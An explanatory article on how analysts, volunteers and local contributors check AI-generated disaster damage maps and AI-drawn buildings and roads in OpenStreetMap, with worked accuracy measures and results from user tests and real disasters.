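# Human review of automated disaster maps: analysts, volunteers and local knowledge

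## What automated disaster maps are and who checks them

An automated disaster map shows a place struck by an earthquake, storm, flood or fire, with at least part of its content drawn by software from satellite or aerial images. Relief organisations use these maps in the first hours and days, before anyone has visited most of the affected streets. The software is fast but makes mistakes, so people check and correct its output at several points. Some are analysts, trained specialists who make maps for a response organisation. Others are remote volunteers, who may never have seen the country, or local contributors, who know details such as which building is the clinic.

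Automated disaster maps include two products. The base map shows buildings, roads and places as they were before the disaster. In the automated damage map, a model marks each building or area as damaged or undamaged. Damage estimates are attached to building footprints, which are the outlines of buildings seen from above. A method that scores footprints therefore cannot mark a house as damaged if it is missing from the base map, even if the house was completely destroyed. Many humanitarian organisations use OpenStreetMap, a free world map edited by volunteers, as their base map. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Building damage assessment* recommends completing and correcting the pre-disaster buildings before anyone starts mapping damage.

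### From satellite pass to field team

On Friday 28 March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake devastated Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. *Microsoft's AI-assisted damage assessment is playing a pivotal role in the aftermath* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the first day of work on one map of the damage. A satellite passed over just after sunrise on Saturday, but clouds covered the city. A few hours later a Planet Labs satellite got a clear view, and the images went to Microsoft's philanthropic research group, the AI for Good Lab. The lab built a model for Mandalay alone because it considers places, disasters and satellite images too varied for one model to work everywhere.

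Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, describe how the lab usually does this, in a procedure it has since packaged as a web platform. An analyst draws shapes on the post-disaster image around some damaged buildings, some intact ones and some background. A small model trains on those examples, from that one image, and then sorts every pixel in the scene. The software lays footprints from an open dataset over the result and computes a number for each building:

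damage fraction = pixels in the footprint that the model marks as damaged ÷ all valid pixels in the footprint

It repeats the calculation with the outline widened by 10 and by 20 metres, because rubble spills outwards and outlines are often slightly misaligned with the image. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two.

For Mandalay, the lab counted 515 buildings with 80 to 100 percent damage and another 1,524 with 20 to 80 percent. These percentages are probably damage fractions of the kind just defined, which measure how much of a building's outline looks wrecked from above, not how much strength an engineer would estimate it has lost. Microsoft shared the analysis with aid groups such as the Red Cross and cautioned that it was a preliminary guide that needed to be verified on the ground.

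UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, made a second map of the same earthquake. UNITAR's *United Nations Satellite Center (UNOSAT)* reports that UNOSAT counted 28,672 buildings and structures with visible damage across central Myanmar. UNOSAT did not start using its AI tool for building damage until late that year, so analysts presumably marked these by eye. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, had too few people to cover the more than 2,000 places it might assess. It chose 700 by considering the damage analysis together with security, logistics and population density. Many field staff could open the maps only as PDF files because their connections kept failing. Some teams went to clusters of marked buildings and took photographs with a phone application, UN-ASIGN, which placed them on UNOSAT's live map. Responders uploaded over 1,000 photographs this way.

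### Which decisions each map serves

The base map shows where people live and how to reach them. Jackson (2026) reports in *Open-source mapping for disaster response* that relief workers in Haiti lacked one in 2010 because the only maps with enough detail belonged to the government and were in buildings that the earthquake had damaged. A base map is also useful before a disaster. In Bali, the disaster agency used new drone imagery to identify exit routes for people living near the volcano Mount Agung.

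Responders use damage maps when they have to choose between places. Robinson and colleagues describe how, in the first hours, organisations have to direct rescue teams, decide how much emergency shelter to prepare and plan aid routes. To plan a route, they need to know that a road exists, which is base-map information, and whether it is still open. HASTE does not yet offer road damage as a standard option, but some services do assess roads. The European service Copernicus estimated that the Myanmar earthquake had affected 11.7 kilometres of road and 17,843 buildings in the 57 areas it examined, according to MIMU's *Conclusion of Copernicus EMS Activation*.

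Debris removal comes later and depends on knowing the total amount of debris. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the UN Development Programme used UNOSAT's AI-assisted damage maps to estimate the volume and location of debris. UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation lab that leads the project behind the tool, reports that the estimate came to more than 4.8 million tonnes, was ready within days instead of weeks, and was used to set priorities for clearance.

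Automated damage maps are harder to use for compensation than for estimating total debris. A debris estimate can be close even if the map gets many buildings wrong, because missed houses offset false alarms, but a payment to a family depends on being right about that family's house. The WFP Innovation Accelerator, part of the UN's World Food Programme, promotes its damage tool as a way to speed assistance to affected households, while Robinson and colleagues describe their own maps as aids to prioritisation that do not replace field validation. On that view, a compensation scheme could reasonably use a damage map to decide where inspectors go first, but should not use it to decide whom to pay.

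### Who makes the maps, and how much is automated

The Copernicus Emergency Management Service is the European Union's mapping service for disasters. Its typical users are civil protection authorities, who can activate it for a disaster anywhere in the world, according to JRC's *Manual for CEMS-Rapid Mapping Products* (2020). Ceccato and Rosales Sanchez (2025), in *CEMS On-Demand Mapping*, give its delivery time as 24 to 48 hours on average and five days at most. Older slides from the service list separate pre-event "reference" and post-event "grading" products, each with a production time of ten hours once the image has arrived. The service uses official data and OpenStreetMap for the reference map, and analysts fill gaps by reading satellite images, according to heise online's *Missing Link*.

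Grading is still mostly handwork. Analysts look at the images and put each building into one of four classes, which IWG-SEM's *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018), a guideline from the international working group of emergency mapping bodies, defines:

- destroyed: the structure has largely collapsed
- damaged: part of the roof has fallen, for example, or heavy rubble surrounds the building
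- possibly damaged: the image leaves the analyst unsure
- no visible damage: walls and roof appear whole

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) confirms that human experts still produce the Copernicus Emergency Management Service's damage maps largely by visual interpretation. In slides from June 2026, the service says it is investigating AI for building damage. It is further along with wildfires, where outlining a burnt area takes 7 to 12 seconds with AI assistance, compared with 2 to 3 minutes for a human interpreter.

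UNOSAT does similar work for UN agencies and other humanitarian organisations, with analysts on call in Geneva and Bangkok (UNOSAT, 2024). Its analysts ordinarily compared images from before and after a disaster, building by building. Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe a version assisted by Google Research models in *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*. Building footprints come from one model or from a source such as OpenStreetMap. A general damage model then produces a rough heatmap of the worst areas. Analysts label a sample of buildings, another model trains on those labels and classifies the rest, and an analyst reviews and corrects the result before UNOSAT publishes it. In the team's own test on nine past emergencies, this method let analysts cover seven times the area and cut the time to a first directional finding by a factor of six. UN Global Pulse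 counts 11 activations in nine countries since the tool went into use in late 2025.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a non-profit that grew out of the Haiti response, works mainly on base maps. Its volunteers used to trace every visible building by hand. According to a post by AWS, which hosts HOT's software, a tool named fAIr now draws the outlines first, and a mapper then reviews, corrects and approves them. HOT has also begun to handle damage predictions, as it did after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026.

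Microsoft's AI for Good Lab has supported responses to 31 disasters since early 2023 and releases its damage layers openly. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, developed the damage tool SKAI with Google Research, and UNOSAT also uses a SKAI model for the final classification in its process. WFP claims that such analysis has cut damage assessment from three weeks to 48 hours, but it does not specify the area covered or the type of output, so the figure is hard to compare with others.

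By 2026, software can draw the outlines, identify the worst-hit districts and classify the thousands of buildings that analysts don't have time to examine. Services vary greatly in how much they rely on it. People still choose the area to map, correct the output and decide what to release.

### Four jobs for people

"Human review" can mean any of four jobs, and they call for different skills.

Before the model runs over the whole scene, a person labels examples of damaged and intact buildings for it to learn from. The model may repeat a labelling mistake on every similar roof in the city. Labelling is optional in UNOSAT's current tool, where an analyst can get a first set of damage scores with no extra training and add labels only to refine them.

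An analyst or volunteer reviews the model's output and accepts or changes what it has marked. A reviewer's mistake usually affects one building. Checking only the flagged buildings is a harder problem, because the reviewer will never find a damaged building that the model missed.

Somebody also has to settle disagreements between two reviewers, between a reviewer and the model, or between two maps. For example, Microsoft's lab mapped the port of Toamasina in Madagascar after Cyclone Gezani in February 2026 and again in late March, and many buildings that counted as damaged on the first map counted as undamaged on the second. Robinson and colleagues list repair, clean-up, changed visibility and model disagreement as possible causes. Whoever settles such a case needs evidence that neither map contains, or the authority to record the building as unknown.

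A field check is an inspection by someone at the site. It is slow, sometimes dangerous, and the only one of the four jobs that adds information from outside the image. Services are starting to plan for field checks from the outset. For example, UNDP's *Satellite imagery guides faster recovery in crisis zones* (2026) announces a framework with UNITAR, UNOSAT's parent institute, that combines satellite analysis and on-the-ground assessments in one damage report.

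### Measuring whether a damage map is right

Studies often use the same three measures. For example, in an invented town of 1,000 buildings, 100 are damaged. A model flags 100 buildings as damaged and is right about 80 of them.

| | Damaged | Undamaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are in fact damaged:

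precision = damaged and flagged ÷ all flagged = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

Recall, which some authors call sensitivity, is the share of damaged buildings that the model flags:

recall = damaged and flagged ÷ all damaged = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

Specificity is the share of undamaged buildings that the model leaves unflagged:

specificity = undamaged and unflagged ÷ all undamaged = 880 ÷ 900 ≈ 98%

Precision and recall are equal here only because the model flags as many buildings as are damaged. Low precision means teams are sent to intact houses, but low recall is worse when people may be trapped inside, because damaged buildings are left off the list. High specificity is easy to achieve where most buildings are intact. A model that flagged nothing would have 100 percent specificity and would still classify 90 percent of the town's buildings correctly, so a single accuracy figure can also be misleading.

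Precision also depends on how common damage is. If the same model were used in a town where only 10 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, with the same recall and specificity, it would find 8 of the 10 and raise about 22 false alarms among the other 990. Its precision would drop to 8 in 30, or about 27 percent.

All of these calculations require knowing which buildings are damaged. Often that knowledge comes from a person looking at the same kind of image the model used. This image-based validation measures how closely the model agrees with that person's reading of the image. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own figures, except in cases such as the 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, where they had field data.

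Agreement of this sort is weaker evidence than agreement with a field survey because the expert and the model both miss damage that is not visible from above. Cioppa and colleagues note that an overhead view hides façades and that cracks or internal collapse often do not show. According to the IWG-SEM guideline, a building classed as "no visible damage" may still have structural damage, whatever the resolution of the image. Suppose that in the invented town the 100 damaged buildings were those an expert could pick out from above, and that a field survey finds 40 more with cracked walls under sound roofs. The model flagged none of them, and further work on the image would not have revealed them. Precision stays at 80 percent, but recall falls from 80 percent to 57 percent (80 out of 140).

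A Copernicus damage map of Zagreb, reproduced in UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Risk and Recovery Mapping*, has an estimated accuracy of 85 percent or better. The estimate is based on analysts having worked from recognisable items in very detailed images, so it is more an expectation about the method than a measurement of the map. UN Global Pulse reports similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 between AI-assisted and manual assessments, but both rely on views from above. The score is an r². If this is the ordinary squared correlation, it measures whether the pattern of damage matches but not whether the amount does, so a map showing exactly half as much damage as the manual assessment in every district would still score a perfect 1.

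Image-based validation is still useful because it is quick, catches the model's visible errors, and fairly tests whether software can replace an analyst who would have had only the image. Field evidence also has gaps, which depend on where people go. The teams in Myanmar visited clusters of buildings already marked as damaged. Photographs from such places can show that a marked building is intact, so they can be used to check precision, but they provide little information about recall because most of the damage a map has missed is elsewhere.

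## Checking AI-drawn buildings and roads before they enter the base map

A building's damage estimate depends on its outline on the base map. If two adjoining houses share one outline and one of them collapses, the estimated damage fraction is about half, which is wrong for both houses. If an outline is ten metres off its roof, the estimate is partly based on the yard next door. Software now draws many of these outlines, so before anyone looks for damage, people have to decide which of its buildings and roads belong on the base map.

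### How fAIr works

HOT's tool fAIr trains a small model for one area, and a person then goes through the outlines that the model proposes. It needs some finished mapping to begin with. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team expects part of the area to be fully mapped and validated already, because the model learns from those buildings. After that, the work follows the steps in the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *User Manual for fAIr*:

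1. A mapper picks a drone image from OpenAerialMap, an open library of aerial imagery, and marks out a training area on it.
2. fAIr fetches the buildings that OpenStreetMap already has there. The mapper compares them with the image, corrects and realigns the outlines, and uploads the fixes to OpenStreetMap.
3. fAIr fetches the corrected outlines and trains a model on them. The mapper looks at graphs of the model's accuracy and publishes the model if they look good enough.
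4. A mapper opens an area that needs mapping, zooms in and presses "Detect". The model lays its proposed outlines over the image.
5. The mapper accepts, edits or discards the proposals and sends the result to OpenStreetMap.
6. The mapper can also submit the corrections as feedback, which a project manager reviews before the model learns from it.

HOT wants people who live in the area to trace the training examples because they are more likely to know whether a grey rectangle is a house or a water tank. If they get it wrong, the accuracy graphs are unlikely to show the mistake, since those graphs measure how well the model matches the tracing.

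In a bulk import, nobody checks each outline individually. A company such as Microsoft runs a model over whole countries and publishes the result, and a mapper loads a large batch into OpenStreetMap, perhaps after looking at a sample. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) says it does not plan mass imports from fAIr. MapWithAI, a service that offers mappers ready-made AI buildings and roads, is one arrangement between bulk import and individual review. Mappers copy fewer than 100 buildings at a time from its AI layer into the map, according to HOT's *Welcome To The fAIr Wiki*. Even with that limit, a mapper can add 90 outlines without looking closely at any of them.

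Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* reports that three quarters of the AI-generated buildings on the map are in five countries, and that mappers modify them less often than other buildings. The university takes this as a sign that nobody is keeping them up to date. The outlines may instead have needed little correction, since they generally met the quality their producers had promised. But the models also missed many buildings, which a low rate of edits to existing outlines does not reveal.

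Niroshan and Carswell (2026), in *Addressing GeoAI Governance*, propose a way to combine bulk imports with human review. Their prototype measures the geometry of each incoming outline and either accepts it, rejects it or sends it to a person. In Dublin it accepted 93.6 percent of buildings automatically and cut the reviewing work by a factor of 14. But it checks only the outline's shape and doesn't compare it to a trusted map, so a well-shaped outline of a demolished house would presumably pass. They built the prototype for one urban area, so a team mapping an informal settlement would have to test whether its thresholds work there.

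### The Masaryk University test

HOT's developers asked geographers at Masaryk University in Brno to compare fAIr with manual mapping. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) describes the test, which the geographers ran in November 2024 with 26 people, 14 of them beginners and 12 experienced. Each person mapped buildings for 45 minutes in fAIr and 45 minutes by hand in JOSM, a desktop editor for OpenStreetMap. One group started with fAIr and the other with JOSM, and each person mapped a different location with each tool. Validators then judged which buildings were correct.

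People were slower and less accurate with fAIr than with JOSM. They mapped 1.97 buildings a minute with fAIr and got 78.22 percent right, compared with 4.23 a minute and 86.08 percent in JOSM. Multiplying speed by accuracy gives the number of correct buildings per minute, which matters more to anyone waiting for the map. The last two columns are approximate because they come from group averages.

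| | Buildings per minute | Correct | Correct buildings per minute | Wrong buildings per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, fAIr | 1.84 | 75.38% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Experienced, JOSM | 5.69 | 93.45% | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Beginners, fAIr | 2.08 | 80.41% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Beginners, JOSM | 2.89 | 79.28% | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Experienced mappers' useful output fell by nearly three quarters when they switched to fAIr, and about a quarter of what they produced with it was wrong. Beginners' useful output fell much less. Their accuracy hardly changed, and they added slightly fewer wrong buildings because they worked more slowly in fAIr.

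Oddly, beginners scored higher than experienced mappers in fAIr. With groups this small, that may be chance. The tool may also be a factor, since participants complained that fAIr did not let them map complicated buildings properly and often merged separate buildings into one outline. Being able to spot a wrong outline helps a skilled mapper little if the tool makes it hard to fix. Errors were more common where buildings stood close together or the imagery was poor.

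Poor outlines probably don't explain all of the lost time. Experienced mappers took about 10.5 seconds per building in JOSM (60 ÷ 5.69) and about 33 seconds in fAIr, so they could have discarded every proposal, drawn the building from scratch in JOSM and still finished sooner. Some of the delay must have come from the software, either from waiting for predictions or awkward editing.

The result may not apply directly to the current tool, partly because the test used the first version of fAIr, with a model called RAMP. HOT has since added a different type of model, YOLO, and worked on making predictions faster. fAIr might also compare better with JOSM on roads, because JOSM has specialised tools for drawing buildings but no equivalent for roads.

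### Why other tests found that AI helped

An earlier test at the same university had the opposite result. In June 2022, Fila and Štampach tested 83 people at a Dutch mapathon, an event where volunteers map together. Each person worked for about an hour. Thirty-eight used iD, a simple editor many newcomers start with, and 45 used RapiD, a version of iD with AI-drawn buildings already laid over the image. The iD group mapped 933 buildings, of which 371 were correct. The RapiD group mapped 6,937, of which 5,906 were correct. Fila and Štampach call these results only indicative, partly because the groups differed in size and the test did not separate people by experience.

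Comparing the speeds resolves much of the disagreement. The RapiD group produced about 2.2 correct buildings per person per minute, while beginners drawing by hand in JOSM in the 2024 test produced about 2.3. The people and places were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ready-made outlines made newcomers about as fast as they could have been with a better drawing tool. Hand tracing in iD was much slower, at about one correct building every six minutes.

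HOT ran its own comparison of RapiD and iD in 2021. bo_hot (2021), who posted the findings on OpenStreetMap, reports that AI assistance made beginners much faster without significantly affecting the quality of their mapping. Advanced mappers slowed down at first and then became more efficient, also without losing quality. When a reader asked why HOT had not tested JOSM, bo_hot replied that most beginners had never used it. That is a fair reason for a study of beginners, but the results don't show how AI assistance compares with the quickest manual method.

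The same post warns of a "validation bottleneck", in which beginners produce more buildings at beginners' quality and so give the people who check them more work. The Dutch figures show that this can happen even when accuracy improves. Only 15 percent of buildings were wrong in RapiD, compared with 60 percent in iD, but each person in the RapiD group still left about 23 wrong buildings, compared with 15 in the iD group. A validator also had to look through six times as many buildings per mapper to find them. In HOT's Tasking Manager, which divides a project into small squares for volunteers, experienced mappers do this validation (datos.gob.es, 2026). Experienced mappers gained least from fAIr in the Masaryk test, so it may be better for them to validate than to review proposals.

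### The claim that fAIr doubles efficiency

NetHope, a technology consortium of aid organisations, has publicised a much more favourable figure. *fAIr, Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT)*, the introduction to its case study of the tool, credits fAIr with "doubling mapping efficiency" and with nearly doubling the speed of mapping, but describes no test. In *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, NetHope's later review of 11 such case studies, Mandefro (2026) reports "80% faster building identification" and doubled throughput. If 80 percent faster means 1.8 times the speed, it is probably the same figure as the near doubling in the case study's introduction.

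The likely source is HOT itself, which states on its fAIr wiki that tests show a 100 percent speedup over manual mapping but does not name the tests, the editor used for comparison or the number of people involved. Mandefro acknowledges that the review relies on self-reported information and is not a formal evaluation. The review names Masaryk University as fAIr's partner for scientific validation but does not mention that mappers in the university's test worked at less than half their manual speed.

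AI assistance could still double mapping speed in some settings. Doubling would even be a modest estimate for newcomers who are given good outlines, compared with tracing by hand in iD. In Freetown, Sierra Leone, HOT trained students and residents to use fAIr on about 550 square kilometres of drone imagery. The local coordinator told AWS that spending less time on tracing left the team more time for fieldwork. This first-hand account is useful, but it is not a measurement. An organisation planning a base map should not count on finishing in half the time.

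Other research on fAIr has examined the models, not their users. *Mapping with fAIr* (Zanchetta, Najjar and Sharma, 2024) compared the first model's output with OpenStreetMap outlines on 8,400 images from 25 regions in 21 countries, grouped by roof type, building density and degree of urbanisation. *An academic insight on the functioning of fAIr* (2025), a talk at State of the Map Europe, a conference of OpenStreetMap contributors, extends that work to the newer model. Such studies can help a team predict where outlines will be poor, but they can't show whether a mapper finishes sooner. The Masaryk team suggested repeating its test with YOLO, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

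### AI-assisted roads in OpenStreetMap

A single error in a mapped road can affect a whole journey. A false road between two villages may send a convoy to a riverbank, and a missing road may make a reachable village look cut off. In *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2026) studied roads that a model drew and a person then checked. They read the OpenStreetMap community's discussions of such roads and tested whether machine learning could identify them in the database.

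OpenStreetMap contributors accept that AI speeds up mapping in neglected areas. They object that mappers often fail to tag machine-made roads as machine-made, that the roads are added without local context, and that large companies gain influence over the map. State of the Map Europe's *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* (2025), the summary of Andorful's conference talk, adds that contributors don't want machine-made content treated as authoritative, because the project values checking the map against the ground. Informal norms used to be enough, but some contributors now want formal oversight from the OpenStreetMap Foundation.

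Tagging would matter less if software could recognise these roads afterwards. Researchers hoped it could do so from the nodes, the points that are joined by straight lines to form a road on the map. *Discerning Undeclared AI-Generated Data in OpenStreetMap* found that Microsoft's AI roads had evenly spaced nodes, while volunteers' spacing varied a lot. Frančula (2026) reports in *Roads Generated by Artificial Intelligence in OpenStreetMap* that Andorful and colleagues pursued the idea with data from Malaysia and Tanzania. Their classifiers did best on benchmark roads that no person had edited and worse on real AI-assisted edits. Adding patterns in time improved the results, but those patterns are unstable.

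Every node that a mapper moves removes some of the regularity that the classifier uses to identify AI-drawn roads. Andorful and colleagues think current classifiers may work best on fresh AI roads that people have barely changed. A project could therefore use one to look for roads that nobody has reviewed properly, but it can't rely on one to reconstruct the origin of a whole map. AI-drawn and human-drawn building footprints also overlap too much in shape for anyone to separate them reliably, according to Tockner (2026) in *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap*.

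Andorful and colleagues warn that "validation-loop bias" and an "accountability sink" could erode data quality. They appear to use the first term to mean that human approval can turn a model's mistakes into the standard for later models. Suppose a model draws a dry riverbed as a track and a volunteer approves it, so the track enters OpenStreetMap. The next model trained on OpenStreetMap learns to draw riverbeds as tracks, and anyone who tests that model against OpenStreetMap will count those tracks as correct. fAIr could be exposed to this problem because it uses OpenStreetMap both as training data and as the destination for its results, according to State of the Map Europe's *fAIr* (2025). HOT's requirement for a validated training area helps only if the validators look at the image afresh.

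In writing about organisations, an "accountability sink" is an arrangement that leaves nobody answerable for a decision. In mapping, everyone involved can describe their part accurately and still leave nobody answerable for a false road. The company that trained the model can say that a person approved the road. The volunteer can say that the software proposed it and that it looked plausible. The organisation that used the map can say that it followed a process with human review.

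### What reviewers do with a proposed road

All of this assumes that people sometimes approve roads they should have changed, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do. *AI-assisted mapping* describes an experiment that HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, set up in Ghana to find out. The 37 participants were YouthMappers, members of student mapping groups, 24 from the University of Ghana and 13 from the University of Cape Coast. They used the map editor JOSM to edit Meta's AI-generated roads in regions they knew. They could change anything they thought was wrong and accept anything they were certain they could not improve.

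HeiGIT gave some participants their own area and others the same area as someone else, without telling them, to compare how different people handled the same roads. Participants also rated the quality of the AI data, their trust in it and their confidence in their own result. HeiGIT plans to break the edits down into individual actions and examine whether people who trust AI more check it less critically. Its March 2026 post describes the research questions but gives no results.

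The shared areas may turn out to be the most informative part, because researchers can compare how different mappers treated the same road. HeiGIT reasons that mappers move a node because they have found something to correct. But if a mapper leaves a road unchanged, the road may be right or the mapper may not have looked, and researchers can't tell which without a comparison. If one person reroutes a road and three others accept it unchanged, somebody has probably made a mistake, and a researcher can check who.

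Familiarity with the region may help less than it seems, because each area covered about 7,885 square kilometres, roughly a thirtieth of Ghana, and no student knows every track in an area that size. HeiGIT also doesn't describe any checks on the ground, so even if every mapper made the same edit, that would show that they agreed, not that a road is passable.

### A checking procedure

A reviewer should check the image before the outlines. Machine-drawn building outlines often come from an older image than the one the mapper is viewing. For example, HOT's wiki says Microsoft's outlines came from Bing imagery that was often older than other available images, so they may not line up. If a whole neighbourhood is shifted the same way, the mapper should align the images first rather than drag buildings one by one. For a map of the place before a disaster, the image must also predate the disaster.

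For each proposed building, the reviewer then checks that:

- there is a building there, and not a shadow, a vehicle or a walled yard
- the outline covers one building, and two adjoining houses have an outline each
- its position, size, shape and rotation match the building, which is what the validators assessed in the 2022 test
- it does not duplicate or overlap a building already on the map

Finally, the reviewer hides the proposed outlines and scans the area for buildings the model missed. Checking only the outlines would not reveal these buildings, and a building without a footprint will not get a damage score later.

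A proposed road takes more judgement. The reviewer follows it from end to end to make sure it is not a stream, fence line or field edge. It has to share a node with the road network, because route-planning software treats even a one-metre gap as a dead end. The reviewer also looks for a bridge or ford wherever the road crosses water. Images rarely show whether a lorry can use a track, so a reviewer who doesn't know should leave the surface and access tags blank for someone local to fill in.

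Tracing afresh is often quicker than correcting. A reviewer can drag a stray corner into place, but a merged block or a badly rotated outline usually calls for deleting and redrawing. For the project as a whole, there is a simple test of whether to use the proposals at all. Let *a* be the time it takes to inspect a proposal, *t* the time it takes to draw a building by hand, and *p* the share of proposals that are good enough to accept unchanged. If mappers redraw all the rest, the proposals save time when:

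a + (1 − p) × t < t, which simplifies to p > a ÷ t

If inspecting a proposal takes 4 seconds, more than 38 percent of proposals must be usable as they are to save time for an experienced mapper, who needed 10.5 seconds to draw a building by hand in the Masaryk test. For a beginner, who needed about 21 seconds, the threshold is 19 percent. The formula leaves out loading and deleting, so the real thresholds are higher. It is sensible to have a few mappers try each method for 20 minutes on a typical part of the area, have a validator count the correct buildings, and choose the faster method. Dense centres and scattered outskirts may need different methods. Participants in the Masaryk test suggested combining the two by mapping quickly in fAIr and refining the results in JOSM.

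OpenStreetMap has no consistent scheme for tagging machine-made features, so each project has to choose one and document it. Contributors have asked for standard tags on the features or for labels on the changeset, which is a batch of edits uploaded together. It is best to use both. A source tag on the building or road, in the wording that the data's producer recommends, stays with the feature when someone downloads the map. The changeset comment can give the tool and model version, the name and date of the image, and whether the mapper inspected every feature or only a sample. OpenStreetMap also records the account that uploaded each changeset, so the approval can be traced to that account.

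Mappers should keep the source tag if they only adjust a proposal, but leave it off if they delete the proposal and draw the building by hand. If a model is later found to have merged houses across half a city, the project can use the tag to find that model's buildings, send them back for review and keep them out of the next model's training data.

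## What automated damage maps show and what they miss

With a corrected base map, a damage model can score the outline of each known building. Published accuracy figures for those scores vary widely. One map of a burnt town in Hawaii agreed almost perfectly with its reference, while two maps of Turkish cities each missed four of seven damaged health facilities. Some of the variation comes from the kind of disaster and some from the choice of reference, because some teams compare their map with a field survey and others with a person's reading of the imagery.

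### Results from real disasters

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab has published scores for several of its maps. The Rolling Fork figures below come from *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023), and the others come from the lab's later HASTE report (Robinson and colleagues).

| Map | Precision | Recall | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork tornado, Mississippi, March 2023 | 86% | 80% | Field survey |
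| The same Rolling Fork map | 96% | 74% | Reading of imagery |
| Maui wildfire (Lahaina), August 2023 | 96% | 99% | Probably a reading of imagery |
| Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica, October 2025: Black River | 82% | 96% | Reading of imagery |
| Hurricane Melissa: Montego Bay | 71% | 86% | Reading of imagery |
| Hurricane Melissa: St. Elizabeth, from aerial images | 91% | 76% | Reading of imagery |

The HASTE report does not name the reference used for Maui, but it explains that where field data were missing, the lab's figures measure agreement with an expert's reading.

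The American Red Cross had assessed 909 addresses in Rolling Fork on the damage scale of FEMA, the US disaster agency. The lab matched 830 of them to a building footprint within 20 metres. It counted buildings rated "major damage" or "destroyed" as damaged, and it treated a building as flagged if the model had marked any part of its footprint as damaged.

The lab then counted only destroyed buildings as damaged, which gave a precision of 84 percent and a recall of 90 percent. Together, the two results show that the map missed most buildings with major damage. Of every 100 flagged buildings, about 84 were destroyed and 2 had major damage. If those 84 were 90 percent of all destroyed buildings, and the combined 86 were 80 percent of all damaged buildings, then about 93 buildings were destroyed and about 108 were damaged in total. That leaves about 15 with major damage, of which the map flagged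 only 2. The overall recall of 80 percent therefore mostly reflects how well the map found buildings that the tornado had destroyed.

The second row of the table comes from 250 randomly chosen buildings that someone at the lab labelled from the satellite image. Against these labels, the map's precision was ten points higher than against the field survey, apparently because some buildings that looked damaged from above had less than major damage on the ground. Its recall was lower, perhaps because the person reading the image also counted lighter damage that the field test classed as undamaged.

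Lahaina was an easier case, since a burnt-out house looks very different from an intact one. The lab could download the imagery at 9 am Pacific time and delivered its map by 1 pm. The map showed 1,700 damaged buildings, at least 1,200 of them destroyed. Hurricane damage ranges from a few missing tiles to complete destruction, and the Jamaican scores are lower and vary more. In Montego Bay, the person checking the sample disagreed with nearly three in ten of the flags.

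The Jamaican scores also cover only the buildings visible to the satellite. Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 footprints in Black River and 17,000 of the 61,000 in Montego Bay. If damage was as common under the cloud as in the clear areas, the Black River map identified about 39 percent of the damaged buildings there (0.96 × 45,000 ÷ 110,000), not 96 percent. The lab's data files mark hidden buildings as unknown, but anyone who looks only at the flagged buildings could easily mistake a clouded district for an intact one.

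The lab estimated that Black River had 31,000 damaged buildings, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 26,000 to 37,000. The interval accounts for random variation in which buildings were included in the validation sample, but not for damage that the person labelling the sample could not see, so a field count could fall outside it.

### Health facilities after the 2023 Turkey earthquake

*Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) uses two damage maps to identify which health facilities were damaged, a question relief planners would ask. Microsoft's lab and its partners made one map, and Google Research made the other with the World Food Programme. The researchers laid both over the locations of 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies in the cities of Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun.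 On the Microsoft map, they counted a facility as damaged if the model had marked more than 40 percent of its footprint as damaged. On the Google map, they counted it if the model had classed it as "major damage" or "destroyed".

The comparison covers 7 damaged and 31 undamaged hospitals and dialysis centres. It leaves out the pharmacies because the researchers had no reference for them. Each map identified 3 of the 7 damaged facilities, a sensitivity of 43 percent. Microsoft's map wrongly marked 2 undamaged facilities as damaged and Google's marked 1, for specificities of 94 and 97 percent. With so few buildings, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 10 to 82 percent, so the study gives reason for caution about these maps but does not measure their accuracy precisely.

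The Turkish Nephrological Institute supplied ground data on the dialysis centres, but two members of the study team judged the hospitals from satellite images. The Microsoft map detected all three damaged hospitals and none of the four damaged dialysis centres. Google's detected two of the hospitals and one of the dialysis centres. Both maps may have done much better on hospitals because the reference data for those also came from images. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest instead that hospitals are easier to assess because they are larger and stand further from their neighbours. Seven damaged buildings are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

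The two maps often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters here because most facilities were unmarked on both maps. Microsoft's map marked 51 of the 492 facilities and Google's marked 21. Two unrelated maps with those totals would still agree on about 86.3 percent of facilities, nearly always because neither had marked them. A kappa of 0.32, the value in the study, implies that the real maps agreed on about 90.7 percent:

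(0.907 − 0.863) ÷ (1 − 0.863) ≈ 0.32

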